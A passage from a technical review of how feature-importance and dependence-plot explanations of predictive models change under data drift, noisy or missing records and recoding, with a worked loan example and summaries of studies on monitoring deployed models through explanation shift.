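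He explained individual scores with ExIFFI, a method designed for isolation forests. It follows a transaction down each tree. At every split, it divides the number of training cases before the split by the number on the transaction's side after it, and adds the result to the score of the feature used in the split. If a split separates 10 cases from 90, a transaction among the 10 adds 100/10 = 10 to that feature's score, and one among the 90 adds about 1.1.

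To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced a transaction's five top-ranked features with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in its anomaly score. Replacing only the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, so the method found features that affected the model's score.

| Model | Fidelity in window 1 | Fidelity in window 4 | Change |
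|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.0349 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Trained on window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Trained on window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Trained on window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Trained on window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

Ozechi concludes that drift reduces the fidelity of a frozen model's explanations. The last row suggests another reading, because the model trained on window 4 also had lower fidelity in window 4 than in window 1, and its explanations can't have become outdated on its own training data. Something about the later transactions apparently made the top five features less influential in every model. Importance also became slightly more spread out in the frozen model, where the top five features' share of the total fell from 18% in window 1 to 17% in window 4. A smaller effect from these features doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking was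 wrong.

Ozechi also tested whether old explanations still work for a new model. For each window, he trained another forest on all the data up to that point, replaced the features that the frozen model's explanations ranked highest, and measured the effect on the new forest's scores. Replacing these features had 72% to 77% of the effect of replacing those ranked highest by fresh explanations, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen over the four windows.

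Ozechi describes the gap as a constant effect of using an older explanation and recommends new explanations after every update. The recommendation is sensible, but drift may not be the main cause of the gap. The gap was already 25% in the first window, when about 86% of the new forest's training data was also in the old one's. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so even two forests trained on identical data would have somewhat different explanations. Ozechi doesn't report a comparison with a forest retrained on the original data, which would show how much of the gap comes from chance. The large overlap in training data, still 60% in the last window, may also have kept the gap from widening.

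He presents the data as a case of covariate shift without concept shift, because two tests for concept shift found nothing significant. One checked whether fraud labels helped a classifier tell old transactions from new ones. Fewer than 5% of transactions were fraudulent, so the labels could hardly have improved its accuracy much even if the pattern of fraud had changed. The frozen model's area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of how well a model detects rare outcomes, fell by 46%, and the retrained models declined by similar amounts. A change in the pattern of fraud could have contributed to these declines. The fidelity results don't depend on whether the pattern changed, because neither the forests nor the fidelity tests use fraud labels.

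This is a single-author study of one data set, one type of model and one explanation method. ExIFFI explains individual scores from the internal structure of a forest model, so the 9% and the 72% to 77% can't be used as estimates for permutation importance or partial dependence plots.

### Should explanations stay the same?

Meyer and colleagues want explanations to stay the same so that people can act on them. The rejected applicant needs time to raise her salary, and the advice is useless if it expires before she can. In *Towards a Consistent Interpretation of AIOps Models*, Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2021) raise a similar concern about models that predict failures in computer services, which engineers use to find warning signs. They argue that different models for the same task should agree on which features are important, or they will mislead the engineers.

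An explanation also has to be true of the model in use. If the lender replaces f₁ with f₂, decisions depend on the fee instead of the overdraft. An explanation that stayed the same would lead applicants to clear an overdraft that the new model ignores. Requiring agreement between models has the same drawback, because f₁ and f₂ use different features.

The two demands are compatible if the lender stabilises the model and lets the explanation follow it. When f₁ and f₂ fit the new data equally well, the lender can keep f₁ without losing accuracy, and last quarter's advice remains valid. Weight decay, fine-tuning and the method of Bertsimas and colleagues all stabilise the model. Meyer and colleagues' noise experiments suit this goal because the noise gave the networks nothing new to learn about borrowers.

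Keeping explanations stable reduces accuracy when the relationship has changed. After the swap in the loan example, a lender that kept its launch model to protect old explanations would continue approving overdraft users with a steady income, 80% of whom now default. Its error would be 0.176, whereas retraining would bring it back to 0.104. The explanation ought to change in this case, and applicants who acted on the old one have a fair complaint that no training method can prevent. The lender could still honour its earlier advice for a limited time, for instance by also scoring returning applicants with the old model.

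A lender therefore has to check stability and fidelity separately. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) does this for models that predict students' answers from 13 features. It tests whether a ranking stays consistent over repeated runs, and whether accuracy falls when the top features are removed and the model is retrained. Like refitting, the second check can reject a correct explanation of f₁, because a retrained model would use the fee in place of the overdraft. The study also removes whole groups of related features, such as those describing a question's difficulty. Removing the overdraft and the fee together would raise the lender's error from 0.104 to 0.182. This shows that the information matters, but not which of the two columns f₁ uses. To find that out, the lender has to change the inputs to f₁ without retraining it.

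## Noise, missing values and features that change

So far, every record in the loan example has been correct. In practice, applicants misreport their income, clerks miss defaults, and databases drop or redefine columns. These problems can change an explanation even if the borrowers, their risks and the model stay the same. Explanations also contain random error because analysts calculate them from a limited number of cases.

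### Noise in the inputs

Suppose a software fault overwrites half of the entries for B (variable income) with random values. The random values contain the same share of 1s as the real ones, so 10% of entries are still 1. An applicant with an entry of 1 now has a variable income with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and an applicant with an entry of 0 has one with probability 0.05. Among overdraft users, the true default rate is now 0.53 for an entry of 1 and 0.23 for an entry of 0, but the launch model still predicts 0.8 and 0.2.

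The fault raises the model's error from 0.104 to 0.1105, half the increase that a full shuffle of B causes when the data are correct. A full shuffle still brings the error to 0.1170, so the importance of B halves to 0.00648. The importance of A (overdraft use) also falls, from 0.01856 to 0.0134, although every overdraft entry is correct. Much of A's importance comes from the interaction, and the model now applies its large overdraft effect of 0.7 to a group in which the true effect is only 0.43.

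The partial dependence plots don't change, because the model is the same and B's entries have the same frequency as before. A lender that checked only these plots would not detect the fault.

If the lender retrains on the faulty records, the new model learns that a variable income adds 0.53 − 0.23 = 0.3 to an overdraft user's risk, when the true effect is 0.6. The plot for B then rises by 0.06 instead of 0.12, and the importance of B is 0.00324, a quarter of its launch value. In general, if a share s of the entries survives, the importance of B is multiplied by s for the frozen model and by s² for the retrained one. The retrained model's explanation correctly describes the entries in the database but understates the effect of income itself.

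Noise can also shift importance from one feature to another. In the overdraft-fee example, the overdraft and the fee predicted default equally well. If the fee column contained some random errors, retraining on enough data would produce f₁, which uses only the overdraft. An analyst might conclude that fees carry no information about default, when they were only recorded less accurately.

Explanations of single predictions can be sensitive to noise too. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a stability index for these explanations, 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between a case's explanation and its explanations after small, harmless changes. These changes include slight noise in the inputs and a redundant feature, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They report that SHAP and gradient-based methods are often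 unstable. Measures of overall statistical dependence scored higher, but they give one answer for the whole data set, so noise in a single case can hardly affect them. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a complement to tests of fidelity.

### Noise in the outcomes

Errors in recorded outcomes don't affect the plots or surrogates of a frozen model, but they affect permutation importance. Suppose the lender records 10% of outcomes wrongly, at random. A group with a true default rate of p then has a recorded rate of 0.1 + 0.8p, so every difference in risk between groups shrinks by 20%. The launch model's importance scores shrink by the same proportion, to 0.0148 for A and 0.0104 for B, and their order stays the same. If the lender reports ratios, the score for A falls from 1.18 to 1.09. The excess over 1 roughly halves because the noise also raises the original error, from 0.104 to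 0.162.

Many recording errors skew data in one direction. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* used the records of 89,491 Dutch patients to predict heart attacks and similar events. The reference model identified these events from diagnosis and medication codes. A model that used only diagnosis codes missed some events and systematically underestimated the risk.

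The damage is worse if the errors depend on a feature. Suppose the lender loses contact with many borrowers who have variable incomes and records only half of their defaults. Among overdraft users, the recorded default rate for variable incomes is then 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the importance of B drops to 0.0043, a third of its launch value. Among people with no overdraft, a retrained model would also predict 0.05 for those with variable incomes and 0.1 for steady earners. A variable income would then appear in the model's explanation as making these people safer. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error doesn't average out.

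### Random error in dependence curves

Even with perfect records, a dependence curve is only an estimate. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare the curve that an analyst draws with the curve of the true relationship. They split the expected squared error into

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

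- Model bias is the learning method's systematic error.
- Estimation bias comes from the way the analyst computes the curve, for example if some bins of an ALE plot are empty.
- Model variance is the variation between models trained on different samples or with different random seeds.
- Estimation variance comes from the chance selection of cases in the reference data.

The variance of a partial dependence estimate at one value of the feature is the variance of the predictions across cases divided by the number of cases, n. The same rule applies to the rise between two values, using the variance of the changes in prediction. Moving B from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by 0.6 for a fifth of applicants and by nothing for the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error of the rise is 0.24 / √1,000 = 0.0076. If B didn't interact with A, every applicant's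 prediction would change by the same amount, and a handful of applicants would be enough to measure it. An ALE curve with K equally full bins needs more data, because the variance within the bins contributes an error proportional to K/n instead of 1/n.

Heiß and colleagues tested the theory on data generated from three known formulas. They trained boosted trees and a model made of smooth curves with pairwise interactions, tuning one version of each well and deliberately overfitting another. They repeated every setting 30 times with new data.

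For one formula, x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, the two features had a correlation of 0.9. With 1,250 cases, the partial dependence curve for x₁, computed from tuned boosted trees on held-out data, had a squared error of 0.301, of which 0.289 was squared bias. With 10,000 cases the error was still 0.180, again almost all bias. The tuned smooth model had an error of 0.009 on the smaller sample, so the problem lay with the trees. They probably extrapolated badly to combinations of x₁ and x₂ that rarely occur. The ALE curve for the same trees, which avoids most of those combinations, had an error of 0.047.

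Practitioners disagree about whether to draw these curves from training data or held-out data. For permutation importance, held-out data is the safer choice. For dependence curves, Heiß and colleagues found that any bias from using training data was negligible, even when the model overfitted, and mattered less than having more cases. They also tried five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, draws each model's curve from the fifth of the data it was not trained on, and averages the curves. The table shows the total variance for one feature in an overfitted boosting model, with a fifth of the sample held out.

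| Data for the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.086 | 1.02 |
| Held-out data | 0.112 | 4.66 |
| Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.66 |

For partial dependence on training data, only 0.003 of the 0.086 came from the choice of cases, and the rest came from variation between models. If the lender wants to describe one frozen model, that variation isn't an error, and an average over five models doesn't describe that model. Heiß and colleagues leave shifts between training and later data to future work.

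### Intervals for plots and rankings

An interval can describe either one fixed model or the whole process of training a model. For a fixed model, the analyst needs only the variation between cases to calculate the interval. The 95% interval for the rise in the plot is 0.12 ± 0.015 for B and 0.16 ± 0.011 for A.

To rank two features, the analyst should compute an interval for the difference between their scores. With 1,000 applicants, and after averaging over every possible shuffle, the 95% intervals for permutation importance at launch are about 0.0125 to 0.0246 for A and 0.0077 to 0.0182 for B. The difference of 0.0056 has an interval of 0.0022 to 0.0090, which excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap. This is because both scores depend heavily on the same 20 people who have an overdraft and a variable income, so they tend to be too high or too low together. In practice,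 an analyst can draw many samples of applicants with replacement, compute both scores on each, and report how often A comes first.

For the training process, she has to refit the model as well:

1. Draw a sample of the training cases with replacement.
2. Train a new model on the sample.
3. Compute the explanation on the cases that the sample left out.
4. Repeat at least a few dozen times and measure the spread of the results.

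This interval tends to be somewhat too narrow, because the samples overlap and the models differ less than models trained on fresh data would. It also leaves out bias. For the boosted trees with correlated features, the curve had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across repetitions and a bias of 0.54, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side would usually have missed the true curve.

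No interval calculated at launch covers later changes in the population, such as the earlier shift that tripled the rise in B's plot.

### Averaging models before explaining them

An analyst who has trained several models can explain each one and average the importance scores, or average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* finds that the second approach gives more accurate scores for SAGE and for refitting the model without a feature, but makes hardly any difference to permutation importance.

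In the loan example, the two models from the discussion of model class reliance each misstate the overdraft effect by a third, one too low and the other too high. Each has an error 0.00103 above the best possible, so comparing either one with the best model that lacks A gives a refitting score of 0.00825 instead of 0.00928. Averaging the two scores still gives 0.00825, but averaging the models' predictions cancels their errors and restores 0.00928. The two permutation scores are 0.0124 and 0.0247. Their average, 0.0186, is also the permutation score of the combined model, so for this measure it doesn't matter whether the lender averages the scores or the predictions.

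For refitting under squared loss, combining m models multiplies the part of the error that comes from imperfect models by ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, where ρ is the correlation between the models' outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. Combining models reduces this error more when their outputs are less correlated.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* tested this on three simulated problems with 20 features and 512 cases, and then on medical data. In the UK Biobank, a large health study, ten boosted-tree models predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from proteins in their blood. The models explained 54% of the variance on average, and their combination explained 62%. Two proteins that biologists link to insulin and body fat stood out more clearly in the combined model than in the average of the ten models' importance scores, where their error bars largely overlapped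 zero. In the simulations, rankings from combined models also varied less between parts of the data.

This approach suits a scientist who wants to learn about proteins, but not a lender that uses only one of its ten models to make decisions.

### A feature that disappears or changes its coding

Suppose the lender stops collecting income details, and its software fills the B column with 0 so the launch model can still run. Or suppose someone redesigns the application form and reverses the codes, so that 1 now means a steady income. The table compares both changes with the earlier fault.

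| | Launch | Half of B random | B filled with 0 | B's codes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.1040 | 0.1105 | 0.1112 | 0.1760 |
| Importance of A | 0.01856 | 0.01338 | 0.00512 | 0.02240 |
| Importance of B | 0.01296 | 0.00648 | 0 | −0.01296 |
| Partial dependence rise for A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Partial dependence rise for B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Rejections per 1,000 (risk above 0.5) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

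When B is always 0, shuffling the column changes nothing, so its importance is zero. Income still affects defaults, and the model would use it if it had the information. The plot for B still rises by 0.12, because the analyst fills the column with 1s herself when she draws it. The plot for A drops to 0.10, because the model now treats every overdraft user as a steady earner.

With the codes reversed, the model rejects the 180 overdraft users with steady incomes and approves the 20 riskiest applicants. A surrogate tree that reproduced the model exactly at launch still has 100% fidelity. But its rule that "an overdraft and a variable income mean a risk of 0.8" now applies to people with steady incomes, because the label no longer matches the code.

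The errors and importance scores in the last two columns are the same as in the two earlier concept shifts, where income stopped mattering or the two risks swapped. A lender that looked only at those numbers couldn't tell whether it had a dead column, which calls for repairing the data, or a real change in borrowers' behaviour, which calls for retraining on new outcomes. The plot for A separates the two, because it stays at 0.16 under a concept shift. An even simpler check is to count the values in the B column. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) makes the general point that a statistical description of a shift can leave its cause ambiguous, and lists equipment, staffing and protocols as possible sources of noisy, missing or mismatched data.

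The error also depends on what fills the missing column. Zeros raise it by 0.0072. If the model accepts fractions and responds to them in proportion, filling the column with the launch average of 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.26 for overdraft users and raises the error by 0.00648, the same as refitting without B. Random draws from the old values raise it by 0.01296, which is the launch permutation importance. The launch scores therefore let the lender estimate how much losing a feature would raise the error, as long as the applicants and their risks stay the same.

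Default values like these are common in medicine. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes one hospital system's model, which replaced missing values for oxygen delivery with room air. In *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models*, a British team built models for use before surgery. Many patients had no recorded medicines, and the team couldn't tell from the data whether they took none or had incomplete records, so it treated them all as taking none. A dependence plot for the number of medicines would then mix the two groups at zero. Leaving out incomplete records can cause a different error, as in the Dutch heart study, where a model trained only on complete cases overestimated the risk.

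Values can also be missing more often in use than in development. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports that key variables were missing unexpectedly often when an 84-variable model for leukaemia patients ran alongside a Danish record system. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* calls missing risk factors a major obstacle to running clinical models in real time, and proposes approximating the full model with submodels.

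A missing value can be informative. If doctors order a blood test only for patients they worry about, a model may learn that having the test signals higher risk. If the hospital then starts testing everyone, that signal disappears. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls a change in when and what clinicians record a "clinical presence shift". The recorded features and their relation to the outcome can both change even if the patients and their diseases stay the same.

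### Units, categories, definitions and new features

A change of units can cause an obvious error in one model and go unnoticed in another. The model used earlier to explain ALE plots predicts default risk, in percentage points, as 5 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ is months overdrawn and x₂ is missed bills. For someone with 3 months overdrawn and 4 missed bills, it predicts 35%. If the database switches from months to days, x₁ becomes 90 and the prediction becomes an impossible 557%. A tree-based model would instead place nearly everyone who had ever been overdrawn above its highest threshold for x₁ and return an ordinary-looking risk. The permutation importance of x₁ would then mostly reflect whether people had been overdrawn at all.

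New categories have a similar effect. If the lender adds the code 2 for people who live on benefits, a tree that splits B at 0.5 treats them as having a variable income. If the software instead gives each category its own yes/no column, people in the new category have a 0 in all the old columns, and the model may treat them like the baseline group. An explanation made at launch has no entry for the new category in either case.

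A new definition is harder to detect because the column keeps its name and codes. Suppose A used to mean any overdraft in the past year and now means one in the past month, and a random half of the old overdraft users still qualify. The plot for B then rises by 0.06 instead of 0.12, and the importance of B halves to 0.00648. An analyst would see the results for income change, although the lender had redefined only the overdraft feature. The model would also underestimate the risk of the overdraft users who no longer qualify.

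A feature added after training has no importance to a frozen model, however informative it is, but it can change the explanation once the model is retrained. Suppose half of the entries for B are still random and the lender adds a second income column, verified from bank statements. A model retrained on both columns would use the verified one, and the importance of the old one would fall to zero. A report that tracked only the old column would wrongly show income losing all its importance. Grouping columns that measure the same thing avoids this mistake.

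### A benchmark of missing features

In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when features disappear after training. They used 12 data sets, four each with yes/no, multiclass and numerical outcomes. The main comparison covers 24 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and language models. They removed features at random, most informative first, least informative first, or one at a time. So that the models could still run, they filled missing numerical columns with the training average and other missing columns with the most common value.

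The table shows average changes relative to each model's performance with all features. LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted-tree packages, and TabLLM is a language model adapted to tabular data.

| Features removed | LightGBM, yes/no accuracy | CatBoost, yes/no accuracy | TabLLM, yes/no accuracy | CatBoost, error on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6.5% | −3.5% | −2.2% | +25% |
| 60% | −24.9% | −15.5% | −5.6% | +92% |
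| 100% | −35.3% | −33.2% | −8.0% | +167% |

When all features are missing and every column is filled in, a model gives the same answer for every case, so its accuracy is just the share of cases in the class it picks. The last row therefore shows little about how well a model copes with missing information. A small loss can also mean that a model made poor use of its features. The error of one neural network, TabTransformer, rose by only 0.6% on the numerical tasks when all features were missing, but it ranked 19th of 20 with all features present. The general language model in the test, Llama 3 8B, dates from April 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current language models.

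Models trained without the missing features consistently did better than models that had those columns filled in. For a lender that permanently loses a feature, this favours retraining without it over filling in the column.

Cheng and colleagues also measured each feature's correlation with the outcome. The sum of the removed features' correlations had a correlation of 0.74 with the drop in performance. Part of this is automatic, because removing more features increases both. The tests that removed one feature at a time are better evidence, and they also generally showed larger drops for features more strongly correlated with the outcome. Removing a weak feature sometimes improved performance. The ranking by correlation described the data rather than any model, so it could miss features that work only through an interaction, like each toss in the coin example.

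### A hospital changes its record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units, and clinical measurements got new codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. The public version of these records hides the dates, so researchers usually mixed all years together when they tested models. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got access to the year of each stay and could test models in time order.

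They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. For each test year, they retrained four kinds of model on all earlier years. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. One set of models used 181 measurements under their original codes. For another set, experts had grouped the codes into 68 clinical concepts, converted the measurements in each concept to common units and averaged them. One concept combined both heart rate codes, and another combined three kinds of glucose measurement.

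| Model | Largest drop in AUROC, original codes | Largest drop, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the original codes, performance fell sharply after the switch, and most models didn't recover quickly despite yearly retraining. At first, their training data contained no records with the new codes. Testing on mixed years hid much of the problem. The random forest scored 0.82 on mixed years, compared with an average of 0.76 when tested in time order. Combining the codes automatically was less reliable than using the experts' groups.

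Nestor and colleagues didn't compute explanations, but the loan example suggests how explanations would have changed. In a frozen model, the column for item 211 would have contained only filler after the switch, so its permutation importance would have fallen to zero, even though patients' heart rates mattered as much as before. A plot drawn from old records would still have shown an effect of heart rate, and no old explanation would have mentioned item 220045. The models also received an indicator of whether staff had taken each measurement in a given hour, which would have marked every patient's heart rate as unmeasured after the switch.

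Grouping by clinical concept would keep heart rate as a single entry in the explanation across both systems. But averaging the three glucose measurements hides any differences between them, and the experts' groups work only for this hospital's database. Grouping also doesn't remove changes in how often staff measure something. For instance, records of one blood pressure item became more frequent in 2004 without any change of system.

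*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) lists coding changes among the reasons that suicide-risk models based on health records become less reliable over time. Its own model uses 103 features mapped to standard clinical vocabularies, an approach similar to the experts' grouping. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of five heart-surgery risk models that used British records from 2012 to 2019. The study found strong evidence that performance declined and attributed this to changes in the data and in the importance of variables. As the loan example shows, a change in importance can result from a change in the records, so it doesn't necessarily explain why a model got worse.

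## Using explanations to monitor a deployed model

A lender may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default, but it can calculate Shapley values as soon as an application arrives. If those values change when a model starts to fail, they could serve as an early warning. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) notes that monitoring services from Amazon and Google already track feature attributions (the share of a prediction credited to each feature) for this purpose. The paper adds that nobody has established when a change in attributions reliably signals a fall in performance.

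### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the attributions from two periods by training a classifier to tell them apart:

1. Collect a batch of new cases and a set of old cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute the Shapley values of every case with the frozen model.
3. Put the values in one table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and label each row "old" or "new".
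4. Train a second classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the label from half of the rows.
5. Measure its AUROC on the other half, which here is the probability that it ranks a new case above an old one.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the model's current explanations from its earlier ones. A higher value means the explanations have changed, and the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions changed most. None of these steps uses observed outcomes.

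The method can catch shifts that checks on single features miss. Suppose that 20% of loan applicants still use an overdraft and 10% still have a variable income, but now everyone with a variable income also uses an overdraft. The group with both, whose predicted risk is 0.8, grows from 20 to 100 people per 1,000. The distribution of each feature is the same as at launch, and so are both partial dependence plots. If the lender computes all Shapley values against the launch reference data, the best possible classifier separates current applicants from launch applicants with an AUROC of 0.61.

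Mougan and colleagues simulated a similar case with two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. The model predicted their product. With 50,000 cases from each period, a standard test on each feature found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same test on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The model's predictions also changed, so a lender monitoring only predictions could have detected the shift but would not have learned which features were responsible.

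For a model that adds up its features, the interventional Shapley value of a feature doesn't depend on the other features. Its distribution therefore stays the same if the reference data is fixed and only the correlation between features changes. The distribution of the conditional Shapley value can change if the analyst re-estimates the dependence between features on the new data.

Monitoring attributions has two other advantages. If a feature that the model ignores drifts, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, but the Shapley values don't change. And if one feature rises while another falls, the predictions may keep the same distribution even though the attributions have changed. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict who had a long commute, then tested the detector on data from 2018. The detector's AUROC was lowest for California and highest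 for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

### What the detector misses

The method cannot detect a concept shift that doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, because a frozen model's Shapley values don't depend on outcomes. For example, when the two groups of overdraft users swap risks, the detector's AUROC stays at 0.5 even though the loan model's error rises sharply.

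The detector can also raise an alarm when the model is still right. All of the loan model's predictions were correct after the earlier shift in applicants, but the AUROC for that shift is 0.74. A lender that relied on the detector would therefore investigate the harmless shift and overlook the damaging one.

Mougan's later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, shows that attributions can reveal a concept shift once new outcomes are available. In a simulation, the outcome changed from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂², while the overall distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions looked the same. A second model trained on the new outcomes had clearly different Shapley values from the first. But a lender with new outcomes can also measure its model's error directly, so comparing Shapley values is more useful for explaining a failure than for detecting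 it.

Small samples produce false alarms too. With 500 old and 500 new cases in the test half, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.018 when nothing has changed, so a value of 0.53 is weak evidence of a shift. A lender that ran the test every day with a 5% false alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year.

### A test on recidivism data

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) argue in *FMMO* that attributions can stay stable while a model becomes much less fair. One test used a random forest that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data on US defendants. They added noise to the test cases without retraining the model, and measured the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend.

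They also compared the top five features before and after adding the noise, using mean absolute SHAP values and a surrogate decision tree that they refitted to the noisy data. Overlap is the share of features in either top five that appear in both, and rank agreement is the share of the five positions that hold the same feature in both.

The paper reports false positive rates under "low" and "high" drift, but explanations under Gaussian and uniform noise. Low drift appears to be the Gaussian noise and high drift the uniform noise, and the table relies on this match. The uniform noise multiplied features by random factors of 1.5 to 3.5 and shifted them up or down.

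| Random forest on COMPAS data | Low drift (Gaussian noise) | High drift (uniform noise) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, protected group | 37.84% → 44.50% | 37.84% → 70.39% |
| False positive rate, other group | 10.17% → 13.23% | 10.17% → 36.17% |
| SHAP, overlap of top five | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP, rank agreement | 100% | 60% |
| Refitted tree, overlap of top five | 67% | 43% |
| Refitted tree, rank agreement | 60% | 60% |

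Under low drift, the SHAP ranking stayed the same while the false positive rates rose by about 7 and 3 percentage points. Under high drift, the rates rose by 33 and 26 points, but the same five features stayed on top, and only two of them swapped places.

The comparison also uses only a ranking of averages, which can hide large changes in individual values. Mougan and colleagues' detector uses the values for every case and might well have detected the drift. Counting the model's positive predictions, an even simpler check, might also have worked. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each group under high drift, so the model must have identified more of the actual reoffenders while wrongly flagging many more people who did not reoffend. It was therefore predicting reoffending much more often, which the count would have shown.

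Zafar and colleagues propose a framework that raises an alarm if any of several checks fails. The checks cover the overlap and ranks of the top features, the distribution of the inputs, and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. It raised an alarm in all 22 combinations of data, model and drift that they tested. In two of them, the model's AUROC had barely changed, falling from 87.00% to 86.99% for a random forest on consumer spending data and staying at 75.70% for one on German credit data.

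They did not run a control without drift, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and they acknowledge that more negative tests are needed. Combining checks tends to raise this rate. If four independent checks each gave a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one would do so 19% of the time. The refitted tree is a particular concern because Bastani and colleagues found that two trees extracted from the same model can differ considerably even without drift.

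### Do explanations change before performance falls?

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured how early a warning arrives for models that classify graphs (networks of nodes joined by connections). A second model scored how much each connection mattered to the classification, and both models were frozen.

The study defined failure as a loss of coverage by a conformal predictor, which returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. An analyst calibrates the sets to contain the true class at least 90% of the time, but this guarantee can fail when new cases no longer resemble the calibration data. The warning time is the number of 64-graph batches between the alarm and the loss of coverage.

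In the simulations, either of two patterns in a graph was enough to identify a positive case. Most of the simulated changes eroded one pattern before the other. While the first pattern disappears, a model can keep predicting correctly by relying on the second, but its explanations already show the change. The main alarm responds when connections that used to matter lose importance. A signal added later responds when importance moves between types of connection.

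| Change to the graphs | Median warning, main signal | Median warning, both signals |
|---|---|---|
| Connections thin out gradually | 9 steps | 14.5 steps |
| Nodes disappear gradually | 13 steps | 13 steps |
| New nodes replace old ones | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| Connections move to new nodes | 14 steps too late | 8.5 steps |
| Both patterns vanish suddenly | 1 step too late | 0 steps |

Early warning depended on the model having a second pattern it could use. Before any drift, 18 of the 30 models could classify graphs with at least 96% accuracy when the first pattern was missing. When nodes disappeared gradually, the alarm for these models came a median of 29 steps before the failure. For the other 12 models, the median across the gradual changes was −3.5 steps, so the alarm usually came after the failure. An owner can test for this redundancy before deployment, but only if they know which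 pattern is likely to erode.

When unrelated connections became denser, coverage collapsed in all 30 runs, but the main signal never raised an alarm. The added signal detected the change in 29 of the runs, and a much simpler monitor, which compared the number of connections per node, also detected it. With every threshold set to avoid false alarms on a harmless change, the simpler monitor gave a median of 8 steps' warning across the simulations, compared with 3 for the main signal. Explanations therefore didn't provide the earliest warning, though they did show whether the model's use of the graph had changed.

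Szandala and Raczkowski also used real Bitcoin transactions. They first removed highly connected nodes and later made illicit transactions resemble legal ones. The main signal gave a median warning of 27 steps, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. The warning time partly reflects the design, because they scheduled the harmful change for the second stage. When a real darknet market shut down, none of their signals that work without outcomes gave a warning. They had no naturally occurring example of gradual harm on which to test the early warnings.

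### Attributing a fall in performance to features

Once an alarm sounds, an analyst needs to know which change in the data is harmful. Decker and colleagues estimate this without new outcomes:

1. Pair new cases with old ones by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance.
2. Assume that each new case has the same outcome as its old partner.
3. Start from the old partner's features, change them one at a time to the new values, and record how the loss changes.
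4. Average the changes over all orders to get a Shapley value for each feature's contribution to the change in error.

This works quite well for the redesigned loan form, which reversed the codes for income. The share of 1s in the income column rose from 10% to 90%. Optimal transport moves as few entries as possible, so it treats 800 of 1,000 entries as changed, although all of them were. The estimated error rises from 0.104 to 0.162, close to the true 0.176, and the method correctly attributes the whole rise to income.

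The method fails when the risks of overdraft users swap instead. Every new applicant then matches an old applicant exactly, so the estimated error stays at 0.104 while the true error is again 0.176. The method also fails if the lender attracts different people. In the earlier shift, defaults rose from 132 to 268 per 1,000 applicants, but outcomes borrowed from old applicants would still include only 132.

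Decker and colleagues assume that the outcome probabilities for a case and its shifted version differ by at most ε. If the loss also never exceeds 1, the estimated error is within 2ε of the true error. In the swap, ε is 0.6, so the bound is 1.2, which is too loose to rule out any error. The assumption suits a dirty camera lens or a broken sensor, which changes the record of an object but not the object itself.

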